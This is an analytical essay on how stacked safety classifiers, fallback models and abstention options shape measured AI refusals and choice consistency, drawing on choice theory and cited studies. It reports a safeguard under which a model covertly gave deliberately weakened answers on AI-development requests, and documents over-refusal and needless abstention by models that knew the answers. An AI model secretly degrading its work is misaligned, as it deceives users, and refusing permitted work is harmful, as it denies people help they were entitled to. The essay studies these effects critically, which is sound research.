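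Those layers don't control refusals by themselves. In five of the six searches, adding another block sometimes reduced the number of refusals. In the Qwen pair, copying the entire second half of the network restored at least as many refusals as copying the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11. The Qwen hybrid with all the MLP weights also refused 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while the attention hybrid refused none, so the weights that restored proper refusals also caused over-refusal. The Llama hybrids didn't show this, but the researchers had only five harmless prompts for that pair. All these models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold in large commercial ones.

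Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's internal activity instead of its weights. According to Zong and colleagues, Arditi and others found that refusal in each model they studied depended strongly on a single pattern of activity. When they added this pattern, the model refused harmless requests. Wollschläger and others argue that several such patterns are involved. On either account, the model computes its refusal from the whole prompt, so an added option could affect it.

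### Counting refusals at each layer

Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, once each, and used the response metadata to identify which layer had refused. Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals. The input classifier stopped another 794 requests, including 517 that the test sets labelled harmless. The classifier therefore accounted for about half of what users would experience as refusals by Opus 5.

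The other models wrote most of their refusals themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol had 146 blocks and 1,029 written refusals. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 38 blocks and 1,344 written refusals, and its Gemini 3 Flash had 19 blocks and 928 written refusals. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no blocks. GPT-5 mini declined 20.9% of the prompts, and Opus 5 and its classifier together declined 20.7%, so a tester who counted only unanswered prompts would see almost no difference between them. These figures date from August 2026, and companies can change their filters at any time.

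The classifier's share also varied a lot between test sets.

| Test set | Type of prompt | Opus 5: stopped by classifier | Opus 5: written refusals | Other five models: written refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Harmless | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4–2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 17.4% | 6.2% | 7.0–32.8% |
| FalseReject | Harmless | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.2–45.2% |
| EVOREFUSE | Harmless | 10.1% | 2.2% | 2.7–11.9% |
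| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 16.3% | 80.8% | 82.1–97.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 34.6% | 59.7% | 71.2–98.4% |

*Share of prompts refused in Jordan's tests*

On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, Opus 5 wrote fewer refusals than the other five models. Including classifier blocks raises its total to 23.6%, the third highest of the six. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Opus 5 would look like the most permissive model if we counted only written refusals. With blocks included, it declined 94.3% of the prompts, close to the top of the range.

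When a classifier blocks a prompt, the result also doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused it. Opus 5 might have refused none or all of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the classifier blocked, so its refusal rate without the classifier could have been anywhere from 6.2% to 23.6%.

Separating the layers this way depends on reliable technical data, but Anthropic's documents are not entirely consistent about how a model's own refusals are recorded. Its page on streaming refusals classes a refusal written by the model as an ordinary text response, but its billing guide for Fable 5 states that classifier blocks and the model's own refusals both carry the stop reason "refusal". If that were also true of Opus 5, some of Jordan's 794 blocks might be the model's decisions. The results for Haiku 4.5 make a large error less likely, because it wrote 1,990 refusals and none of them registered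 as a classifier block.

Jordan excluded classifier blocks from the experiments on the effect of earlier turns, reasoning that only the model can respond to conversational context. That is probably too strong for Anthropic's models. The company warns users who switch back to Fable after a fallback that the filter may act again if the original request is still in the conversation, so earlier turns can affect the classifier too.

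### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback models

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with some safeguards removed, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user was told. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious, and they sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Overall, Opus 4.8 took over in fewer than 5% of sessions.

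A fourth safeguard covered work on building advanced language models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would at first give deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

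According to Anthropic's revised system card, the original safeguard altered the model's capabilities while it was running. Its replacement sends flagged requests to an Opus model and notifies the user. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

Under the hidden safeguard, Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answer, so the result was neither a refusal nor a fallback. A tester would have recorded an ordinary reply and could have detected the change only by comparing the answer's quality with that of other answers.

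By late 2026, which model answered a flagged request depended on the topic and the model the user had chosen. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the rules for two of the Opus models.

| Flagged topic | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology with both beneficial and harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
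| Building advanced language models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The pharmacology student could ask Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 the same question about painkillers and get all three answers from Opus 5. A tester who overlooked the labels might conclude that three models had given consistent answers.

The arrangement also changes over time and between services. At launch, Opus 4.8 answered requests flagged as distillation, but Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The company updated Fable's biology classifier in its own apps and API on August 6, 2026, and planned to bring the update to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services later. Until then, testers using the same model name on different services could encounter different filters. Results may also differ between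 users, because Anthropic's work on the Opus classifiers includes considering how much it trusts each account.

### Several systems recorded as one

Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5's overall behaviour as a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a filter intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task, so Fable 5's score is a combined result for two models. In another set of about 440 tests, a different AI tried to get harmful help from Fable 5 with its safeguards on, and more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus.

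Outside testers had the same difficulty. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 news article, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered.

In a test of choice consistency, the mixture can look like indecision. Suppose Fable always recommends paracetamol for a headache and its fallback model always recommends ibuprofen. If a classifier flags 30% of the requests and sends them to the fallback model, a tester who records only the recommendations will see what looks like a single assistant that picks paracetamol 70% of the time, even though each model is perfectly consistent. The record also contains no refusals that would hint at the cause, since every request received an answer.

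After a request falls back in the API, Anthropic's servers store which model answered for about an hour and normally send later requests in the same conversation straight to that model. Those later requests don't reach Fable, so the responses to them contain no record of a refusal. If a tester presents ten menus in one conversation and a filter flags the first, the fallback model may well choose from all ten. If each menu had its own conversation, the fallback model might choose from only one and Fable from the other nine. Anthropic warns that the servers may also return to the original model at any time, so the model could change between any two menus.

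Testers using Anthropic's API can recover most of this information if they save the full response and not only its text, because the response includes the name of the model that answered and a list of the attempts made. Ordinary error monitoring misses refusals because the system registers them as successful responses, so Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every fallback answer separately and to set an alert on the gap between the two counts.

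## How filters in sequence produce inconsistent choices

A stack of filters can produce inconsistent choices even when every layer works as its designers intended. Whether it does depends on what each filter checks and what it removes. The painkiller examples here are hypothetical. In each one, the model always ranks ibuprofen first, naproxen second and paracetamol third, and every step is deterministic unless stated otherwise.

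### Removing an option or blocking the request

Suppose a user adds a friend's leftover oxycodone, a prescription opioid, to a list of painkillers. An option-by-option filter checks each drug separately and deletes any that break its rules. The model then picks the best remaining drug, or refuses if none remain. A whole-request filter blocks the request if any drug on the list breaks the rules.

| Menu | Option-by-option filter | Whole-request filter |
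|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen, naproxen | Ibuprofen | Ibuprofen |
| Ibuprofen, naproxen, oxycodone | Ibuprofen | Refusal |
| Oxycodone | Refusal | Refusal |

The option-by-option filter never causes an inconsistency. If refusal counts as an option on every menu, the assistant's choices are the same as those of an unfiltered assistant with this longer ranking:

ibuprofen ≻ naproxen ≻ paracetamol ≻ refusal ≻ oxycodone

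Permitted drugs rank above refusal, from best to worst, and banned drugs rank below it, so refusal is chosen only when everything on the menu is banned. Because the choices follow a ranking, they satisfy WARP. They still do with several such filters in a row, because a drug that fails any of them moves below refusal.

The whole-request filter violates contraction consistency. The assistant picks refusal when the options are ibuprofen, naproxen, oxycodone and refusal. To be consistent, it should also pick refusal when oxycodone is removed, but it picks ibuprofen. This may still be sensible, since a list can be evidence about the person who wrote it.

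The violation disappears if a tester discards refused requests, because the remaining menus contain only permitted drugs and the choices from them follow the ranking.

### A rule that compares two options

Now suppose the first layer removes ibuprofen whenever paracetamol is on the list, because paracetamol is gentler on the stomach. The rule doesn't involve naproxen. The model then applies its usual ranking to whatever is left.

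| Menu | Left after the paracetamol rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen, naproxen | Ibuprofen, naproxen | Ibuprofen |
| Naproxen, paracetamol | Naproxen, paracetamol | Naproxen |
| Ibuprofen, paracetamol | Paracetamol | Paracetamol |
| All three | Naproxen, paracetamol | Naproxen |

The assistant recommends ibuprofen over naproxen, naproxen over paracetamol, and paracetamol over ibuprofen, which is a cycle. Adding paracetamol to the menu of ibuprofen and naproxen also changes the recommendation from ibuprofen to naproxen, although the ranking hasn't changed and the assistant doesn't recommend paracetamol. Naproxen can irritate the stomach too, so the rule doesn't achieve its purpose.

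*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) describes an arbitrator whose choices have exactly this pattern. The arbitrator must choose among three possible divisions, a, b and c. Everyone does at least as well under c as under a, and someone does better, so the arbitrator rejects a whenever c is available. Neither a nor c can be ranked against b in this way. The arbitrator then picks the fairest of the remaining divisions, and a is fairer than b, which is fairer than c. As a result, the arbitrator picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks b when all three are available. Manzini and Mariotti consider this an entirely reasonable way to decide, even though it violates WARP.

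They call a procedure of this kind a rational shortlist method. It uses two relations, P₁ and P₂, each of which lists pairs in which one option beats another. Neither relation can have x beating y and y beating x, but either can leave some pairs uncompared. Write max(S; P) for the options in S that no other option in S beats under P. The choice from menu S is then:

c(S) = max(max(S; P₁); P₂)

For the painkillers, P₁ contains a single comparison, paracetamol over ibuprofen, and P₂ is the model's ranking. The same two relations apply in the same order to every menu.

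Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit this procedure if and only if they satisfy two conditions. Expansion requires that an option picked from each of two menus is also picked when the menus are merged. Weak WARP limits how the menu can affect the choice. Suppose a diner picks steak when the only dishes are steak and fish, and picks steak again when the menu also has several pizzas. Weak WARP then rules out picking fish when the menu has steak, fish and only some of those pizzas.

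With three options, these conditions allow half of the 24 possible choice functions. Six of those allowed follow a ranking, and the other six have a cycle among the pairs, like the paracetamol example. In the 12 that are ruled out, one option beats both of the others in pairs but loses when all three are available. No sequence of eliminations, of any length, can produce that pattern, because an option that wins both of its pairs always eliminates its rivals before they could eliminate it.

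Manzini and Mariotti show that choices from a fixed sequence of such comparisons, of any length, violate WARP if and only if the pairwise choices contain a cycle. So if an assistant's recommendations from pairs fit a ranking but its recommendations from longer lists violate WARP, such a sequence cannot explain the violations.

The whole-request filter has the same structure as the paracetamol rule. When oxycodone is on the list, the first step removes every permitted drug. This leaves only oxycodone and refusal, and the model refuses because refusal ranks higher. The implied cycle is ibuprofen over refusal, refusal over oxycodone, and oxycodone over ibuprofen. A tester would never observe the last preference, because that would require a menu without the option to refuse. A test that looks only for cycles among the listed drugs could therefore miss the inconsistency.

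Suppose a classifier reacts to combinations of options. It allows a request that lists only x and one that lists only y, but blocks a request that lists both because the combination looks suspicious. No sequence of pairwise eliminations can reproduce this pattern. For only refusal to remain, both x and y must be eliminated. They cannot both eliminate each other, so refusal must eliminate at least one of them. But that option beats refusal when it is the only one listed, so it would have eliminated refusal first.

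### Options that the model never considers

Limited-attention models explain similar patterns in another way. In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay assume that a chooser has a stable ranking but considers only part of the menu, like someone who looks only at the first page of search results. They write Γ(S) for the options considered on menu S, and impose one condition:

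If x ∉ Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S \ x).

Here S \ x is the menu without x. The condition means that removing an option the chooser wasn't considering doesn't change which others they consider. The paracetamol rule satisfies it because ibuprofen is already out of consideration when paracetamol is on the list, so removing ibuprofen changes nothing.

Under this condition, an observer can still infer part of the ranking from inconsistent choices. Removing paracetamol from the three-drug list changes the recommendation from naproxen to ibuprofen, so the assistant must have considered paracetamol and still recommended naproxen. The observer can conclude that naproxen ranks above paracetamol, which is correct for this assistant. The usual inference from a single choice, that the chosen drug ranks above the alternatives, would be wrong here because the assistant recommends paracetamol over ibuprofen even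 though it ranks ibuprofen first.

Filtering and inattention can be impossible to tell apart from choices alone. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) proves that two-step choice produces exactly the same choice functions as a special form of limited attention when the comparisons in the first step are transitive and the second step uses a complete ranking. In such a case, an observer who sees only the recommendations cannot determine whether a filter rejected ibuprofen or the model overlooked it.

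Either way, a longer list can lead to a worse recommendation. *When more is less* (Lleras, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a general consequence of considering only some of the options. Here, adding paracetamol to the list makes the model recommend its second-ranked option instead of its first.

If the rule works only some of the time, the choices also violate regularity. Suppose it removes ibuprofen in 60% of requests that include paracetamol. Adding paracetamol to a list of ibuprofen and naproxen then raises naproxen's share from zero to 60%. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, attribute such failures of random utility to choosers who do not consider their favourite option although it is on the menu.

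### When the model misreads the menu

The model by Kops and Tsakas, in which an AI system can misread the menu and pick something outside it, is useful for studying refusals. They write I(S) for the set of options the system acts on when the menu is S, and call I the interpretation operator. The system picks the highest-ranked member of I(S). The operator has to satisfy monotonicity:

If S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T).

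In other words, adding options to the menu can bring more of them into consideration but cannot rule any out. The paracetamol rule breaks this condition because adding paracetamol rules out ibuprofen.

Monotonicity lets an observer infer part of the ranking. Suppose the system picks y from a menu and x from a larger menu that contains the first. It considered y on the smaller menu, so it must also have considered y on the larger one. Since it picked x there, x ranks above y. Kops and Tsakas's No Shifted Cycles axiom requires that these comparisons never form a cycle. They prove that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some monotonic interpretation and some stable ranking can together explain them.

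The whole-request filter passes this test if refusal is treated as a choice from outside the menu. A system that interprets "oxycodone" as "refuse", interprets every other drug correctly, and ranks refusal above everything will refuse whenever oxycodone is on the menu. On other menus, it doesn't consider refusal, so it picks the best drug. The same choices violated contraction consistency when refusal was available on every menu, so the result depends on how the tester represents refusal.

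Two layers together can fail the consistency test even if each would pass it alone. For example, an input classifier might block any request that mentions oxycodone, and a later filter might delete recalled products from the list. The model refuses if nothing is left.

| Menu | Response |
|---|---|
| Ibuprofen, naproxen | Ibuprofen |
| Ibuprofen, naproxen, oxycodone | Refusal |
| Recalled product | Refusal |
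| Recalled product, ibuprofen | Ibuprofen |

Adding oxycodone changes the response from ibuprofen to refusal, so refusal must rank above ibuprofen. Adding ibuprofen to the recalled product changes the response from refusal to ibuprofen, so ibuprofen must rank above refusal. These comparisons form a cycle, so no monotonic interpretation with a stable ranking can explain the choices. Refusal could rank at the top if the system had only the input classifier, or at the bottom if it had only the recall filter, but the combined system would need it in both places.

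Kops and Tsakas suggest correcting misreadings by training the system to read menus better. That wouldn't help here, because both layers read the menu correctly but apply different rules.

Passing the test also leaves much of the ranking unknown. Kops and Tsakas point out that every recommendation could agree with a user's preferences although the system's underlying ranking does not. To identify the ranking fully, they strengthen monotonicity to double monotonicity:

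I(S) ⊆ I(T) if and only if S ⊆ T.

This is much more demanding. They show that the only misreadings it permits are relabellings, in which the system consistently mistakes each option for a different one. In their example, a system with the ranking x ≻ y ≻ z reads x as y, y as z and z as x. When offered y and z, it treats the menu as z and x and recommends x, which isn't available. An observer who saw all of its choices could still work out both the ranking and the relabelling.

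A whole-request filter that bans only oxycodone meets even the stronger condition of double monotonicity, because "refuse" can be treated as a new label for "oxycodone". A filter that bans two drugs violates this condition, which requires different responses to different one-item menus, because the assistant refuses when offered either banned drug alone.

Double monotonicity doesn't guarantee a grounded recommendation, meaning one that comes from the actual menu. To guarantee one, Kops and Tsakas add idempotence, which requires that interpreting a menu a second time changes nothing, or I(I(S)) = I(S). Together, the two conditions force I(S) = S, so the system reads every menu correctly. Kops and Tsakas prove that choices fit this version of the model if and only if they satisfy WARP.

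Groundedness alone is a weak requirement, because an interpretation that can change freely from menu to menu could always consist of just the option the system picked. Any set of grounded recommendations would then fit the model, and we could infer nothing about the ranking from them. Suppose the interpretation must also be monotonic. A grounded system offered only naproxen must pick it, so naproxen is under consideration there and, by monotonicity, on every larger menu that contains it. The same holds for every other option, so the system's choices satisfy WARP. A monotonic misreading therefore cannot explain WARP violations by an assistant that always recommends something from the list.

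### How false alarms add up

Filters also make mistakes. Suppose a filter wrongly flags each harmless option with probability p, independently of the others, and one flag blocks the whole request. The probability of refusing a harmless list of n options is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% false alarm rate per option, the assistant refuses 4.0% of lists of two harmless options, 9.6% of lists of five and 18.3% of lists of ten. The refusal rate rises with list length because each additional option is another chance for a false alarm.

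The refusal rate rises as the list grows, which violates regularity if refusing counts as a choice. If the filter instead deleted only the options it flagged, the assistant would refuse a ten-option list only when all ten were falsely flagged, which would almost never happen. The filter would delete the assistant's top-ranked option 2% of the time, regardless of the length of the list. The assistant's choices would also fit a random utility model, because each pattern of false alarms only moves some options below refusal in the ranking.

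Errors also accumulate across layers. If an input classifier wrongly stops 1% of harmless requests, the model refuses 5% of those it receives, and an output filter blocks 1% of the answers that remain, the total is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 6.9%

These calculations assume independent errors, but real filters often react to features that several options or layers share. The refusal rate for the ten-option list would be 2% if the false alarms always fell on the same requests and 20% if they never coincided. For the three layers, the range would be 5% to 7%. A tester therefore cannot reliably estimate the refusal rate for a long list from the false alarm rate for each option without also knowing how much the errors overlap.

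Suspicious words are one shared cause of false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested filters on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden text to override a model's instructions. One filter, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of prompts with three. If each word had independently carried a 1.77% risk, the rate for three words would have been about 5.2%. The counts are small, and the prompts differed in other ways too. Two other filters, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none of the prompts.

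Extra text can also reduce false alarms. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added documents to 1,569 safe questions from tests of over-refusal, as a search-assisted chatbot would. Harmless Wikipedia text tended to push the input filters' verdicts towards "safe". A long list of ordinary products could have a similar effect, in which case the refusal rate might grow more slowly than the formula predicts or even fall.

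Layers may miss the same things if companies build them from similar models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of results and 60% on another. These rates were roughly double the baseline or more. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The models were answering ordinary test questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety filters.

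Repeating a check with the same filter would not remove errors that all the runs share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied 15 models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values were given less weight. The remaining variation between repeated answers was almost independent. If safety filters behave similarly, running one several times would average out the random part of its errors, but a harmless word that regularly triggers it would still do so.

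Layers can also affect one another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that an experimental stack of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless requests, although separate tests of each one had implied 60%. A safeguard that rewrites a request or adds instructions changes what the next one receives, so the error rate measured for the next one alone may no longer apply.

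### Different explanations for the same choices

Layered filters can make an assistant's choices inconsistent, but so can other mechanisms. The paracetamol rule's four recommendations also fit quite different rankings.

| Ranking, from best to worst | What the assistant fails to consider |
|---|---|
| Ibuprofen, naproxen, paracetamol | Ibuprofen, whenever paracetamol is on the list |
| Naproxen, paracetamol, ibuprofen | Naproxen, when the only other option is ibuprofen |
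| Paracetamol, ibuprofen, naproxen | Everything except naproxen, whenever naproxen and paracetamol are both on the list |

Masatlioglu and colleagues give the explanations in which ibuprofen or naproxen ranks first, though they label the options differently. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) gives the one in which paracetamol ranks first. That explanation uses a different assumption, introduced by Lleras and colleagues, that an option considered on a large menu is also considered on any smaller menu that contains it. It ranks paracetamol above naproxen, which reverses the earlier inference. Any of the three drugs could therefore be the model's highest-ranked option.

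Akgün and Gerasimou used a computer search to list every explanation of this pattern within three models. They found 12 explanations based on two-step shortlists, 11 based on limited attention as Masatlioglu and colleagues define it, and 6 based on limited attention under the alternative assumption.

According to Carpentiere and Petralia, limited attention can explain every choice function on three options and 37.5% of those on four, so a test with only three drugs could never rule it out. Kashaev and Aguiar show that a model with random attention and random rankings can explain any data unless it is restricted further. They propose requiring that the distribution of rankings stay the same for every menu and that the probability of considering a particular set never rise as the menu grows. Data can contradict the model only when both restrictions apply.

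People also make inconsistent choices without any safety filters. Manzini and Mariotti cite a 1991 experiment in which 64% of participants had at least one cycle among three options. Akgün and Gerasimou studied 277 members of a knitting website who chose from every possible menu drawn from four dresses. For 195 of them, each person's choices fit a single ranking. Limited attention fully explained the choices of 75 of the other 82, while two-step shortlisting, which can easily produce inconsistency in theory, fully explained those of only 4.

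A tester can't tell from the recommendations alone whether an assistant's filters cause its inconsistency. Technical records could show which layer acted on each menu, and a developer could run the same menus with one filter switched off to see whether the inconsistency disappears.

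## What changes when declining is one of the options

In experiments, adding an option such as "not sure" often changes an assistant's answers a great deal, even though the assistant could already decline. For example, an assistant asked to choose from a list of painkillers can say that it isn't sure, whether or not the list includes that option.

Suppose a user lists ibuprofen as A and naproxen as B and tells the assistant to reply with one letter. To decline, the assistant has to break the instruction and write a sentence, which we can call a volunteered refusal. If the list includes "C: not sure", the assistant can abstain and still follow the instruction by replying "C". People who write tests usually include "cannot be determined" because it is sometimes the right answer, so the assistant may also reasonably take the presence of option C as a hint that abstaining could be correct.

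A model that is allowed to decline may not use the option well. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) describes a study at two clinical sites in which a model filled in registry fields from live medical records. For each field, it could pick one of the allowed values or abstain. It abstained on 1% of several thousand observations, and rarely on the questions where its accuracy was lowest.

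### Forced and open answers

Some formats press the model to answer and don't list a way to decline. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models from 2023 and 2024 how a person of a given gender, race, religion or disability status would label a text. They let the model explain itself in the unforced prompt, told it to answer only with the label in the semi-forced prompt, and added that it had to pick one in the forced prompt.

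The models refused most often when asked to rate how offensive a text was. With unforced prompts, Qwen1.5 32B refused 52.0% of the time and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7%. Their averages over all three formats were 17.3% and 13.2%, which implies that both models almost never refused the semi-forced and forced prompts. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that models tend to refuse more when not forced, but their figures suggest the opposite for the two Llama 2 models. The 13B version refused 74.3% of unforced prompts and 87.4% overall, so it must have refused more often when told to give only a label.

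All of these models are now old, and newer versions didn't always refuse less. Qwen2.5 32B never refused, and Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the offensiveness prompts, but Gemma 2 9B refused far more of them than the older Gemma 7B, which refused 0.2%. The results show that a low refusal rate can come from an instruction to pick a label, and the label doesn't show whether the model would have declined if allowed to. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals of harmful requests can also weaken when the format leaves no way to decline, and that restoring one helps several capable models.

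### Adding "unknown" to questions that have an answer

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added "Unknown" to lists of answer options where it was never the right answer. The current version of their study focuses on three lightweight commercial models. The researchers used 500 questions from each of six test sets. In two of these, FLD and FOLIO, the model is given some statements and has to decide whether a conclusion is true or false. The other four have four options per question and cover school science (ARC), medical exams (MedQA), 57 academic and professional subjects (MMLU) and logical reasoning (LogiQA).

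| Test set | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD (true or false) | 42.4% | 69.4% | 38.6% |
| FOLIO (true or false) | 19.4% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| ARC | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MedQA | 0.6% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| MMLU | 1.4% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| LogiQA | 3.6% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

*Share of questions on which each model picked "Unknown" in the tests by Ling and colleagues*

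Accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop, from 61.9% to 23.2% on FLD. Relabelling the answers as A, B and C made little difference, so lettered options don't explain why the four-option sets were hardly affected. A likelier explanation is that "unknown" can be the correct answer to a logic puzzle, when the statements neither prove nor rule out the conclusion, but is a much less natural answer to a medical exam question. Some FLD conclusions take up to 20 steps to prove, and a model that fails to find the proof may well answer "unknown".

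The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with other words. "Indeterminate" and "I don't know" made no significant difference, and "Triangular" and "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever its wording, and that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. But one model wrote that it couldn't determine the truth value and would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". With "True" and "False" already on the list, a third option could hardly mean anything but uncertainty. The experiment shows that the exact word matters little, but a model that is really unsure could also behave this way.

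To estimate how much of the abstention was unnecessary, Ling and colleagues took the questions on which the models had picked "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got about 66% right, when guessing would have given 50%. If they knew the answer to a share k of these questions and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k is 0.32. On this rough estimate, the models knew about a third of the answers they had declined to give. A separate check gave a similar figure. In 40.6% of the abstentions, the model's written reasoning had reached the correct label before it answered "Unknown".

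The models also abstained more often on questions they were likely to get wrong. When "Unknown" was available, GPT-5.4-nano answered only 30.6% of the FLD questions, but it got about 76% of those right, compared with 61.9% when it had to answer everything. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 78.4% to about 92%. All three models also picked "Unknown" far more often on a separate set of questions where it was the correct answer. The abstentions therefore reflect real uncertainty as well as a good deal of unnecessary caution.

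Training can make models apply this caution where it isn't warranted. Rath studied small models that can run on phones, and added "Cannot be determined" to 2,376 school science questions where it was never the right answer. SmolLM2 1.7B picked it 14.0% of the time. Rath then trained the model further on data that included questions about social bias where abstaining was correct because they lacked enough information to answer. The resulting versions picked the option on 36% to 99% of the science questions. One of them scored 75% when the option was absent and 4% when it was present, so it could still answer most of the questions but nearly always chose to abstain when that was an option.

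Some tiny models did this without any extra training. SmolLM2 360M picked "Cannot be determined" on 93.4% of a harder set of science questions. The questions had answers, but abstaining was a fair response, because the model's accuracy without that option can't have been much above 30%, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

Rath also let models answer questions about social bias in their own words, with no options shown. No model trained to imitate a larger one refused more than 5.5% of the time. When these models avoided choosing one person, they mostly hedged by mentioning both.

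### Taking the correct answer away

An abstention rate is easier to interpret if the tester also measures it when abstaining is right. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 questions drawn from research on the Arctic. Each question came with four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". One version of each question included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a fourth wrong answer, so that abstaining was right. Each model saw both versions three times, with the options in random order.

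| Model | Abstained, correct answer listed | Abstained, correct answer replaced | Accuracy when it answered, correct answer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | about 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | about 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | about 60% |
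| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | about 52% |

*Results from Wilcox and colleagues; the last column is calculated from their published rates*

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first column as false, because the correct answer was available. Astra did worst by that measure, but it was right about 92% of the time when it answered, while 5.6 Terra answered everything and was wrong almost half the time. Whether Astra was too cautious depends on how many of the skipped questions it would have got right, which the experiment didn't measure. No expert reviewed the questions, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

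Replacing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Models' lack of knowledge can't fully explain why the increase was so small. Astra had picked the correct answer in about 34% of trials. If it had been sure enough of those answers to reject any substitute, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 points instead of 11.

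Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, distinguished missing knowledge from failure to reject a list with no correct answer. They removed the correct answer from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and told nine models to abstain if no option was valid. They also told the models that a correct answer would score 4 points, a wrong one minus 1 and abstaining 0. The models still picked a wrong option between 9.9% (Gemini 3.0 Flash) and 52.2% (GPT-4.1-nano) of the time. The rate was 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

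Kim and Jung then looked only at questions that a model had answered correctly in every run when the right answer was listed. GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10.2% of these and Sonnet 5 on 19.4%, so lack of knowledge explains little of the problem. The failure may be worse outside mathematics, where a model can't always calculate the answer and see that it is missing. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics.

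The wording of the instruction mattered much more than the size of the penalty.

| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 1, without being told to reject invalid lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 10.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% | 31.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8% | 45.5% | 46.4% | 75.7% |

*Wrong options picked on questions the model had reliably solved, from Kim and Jung*

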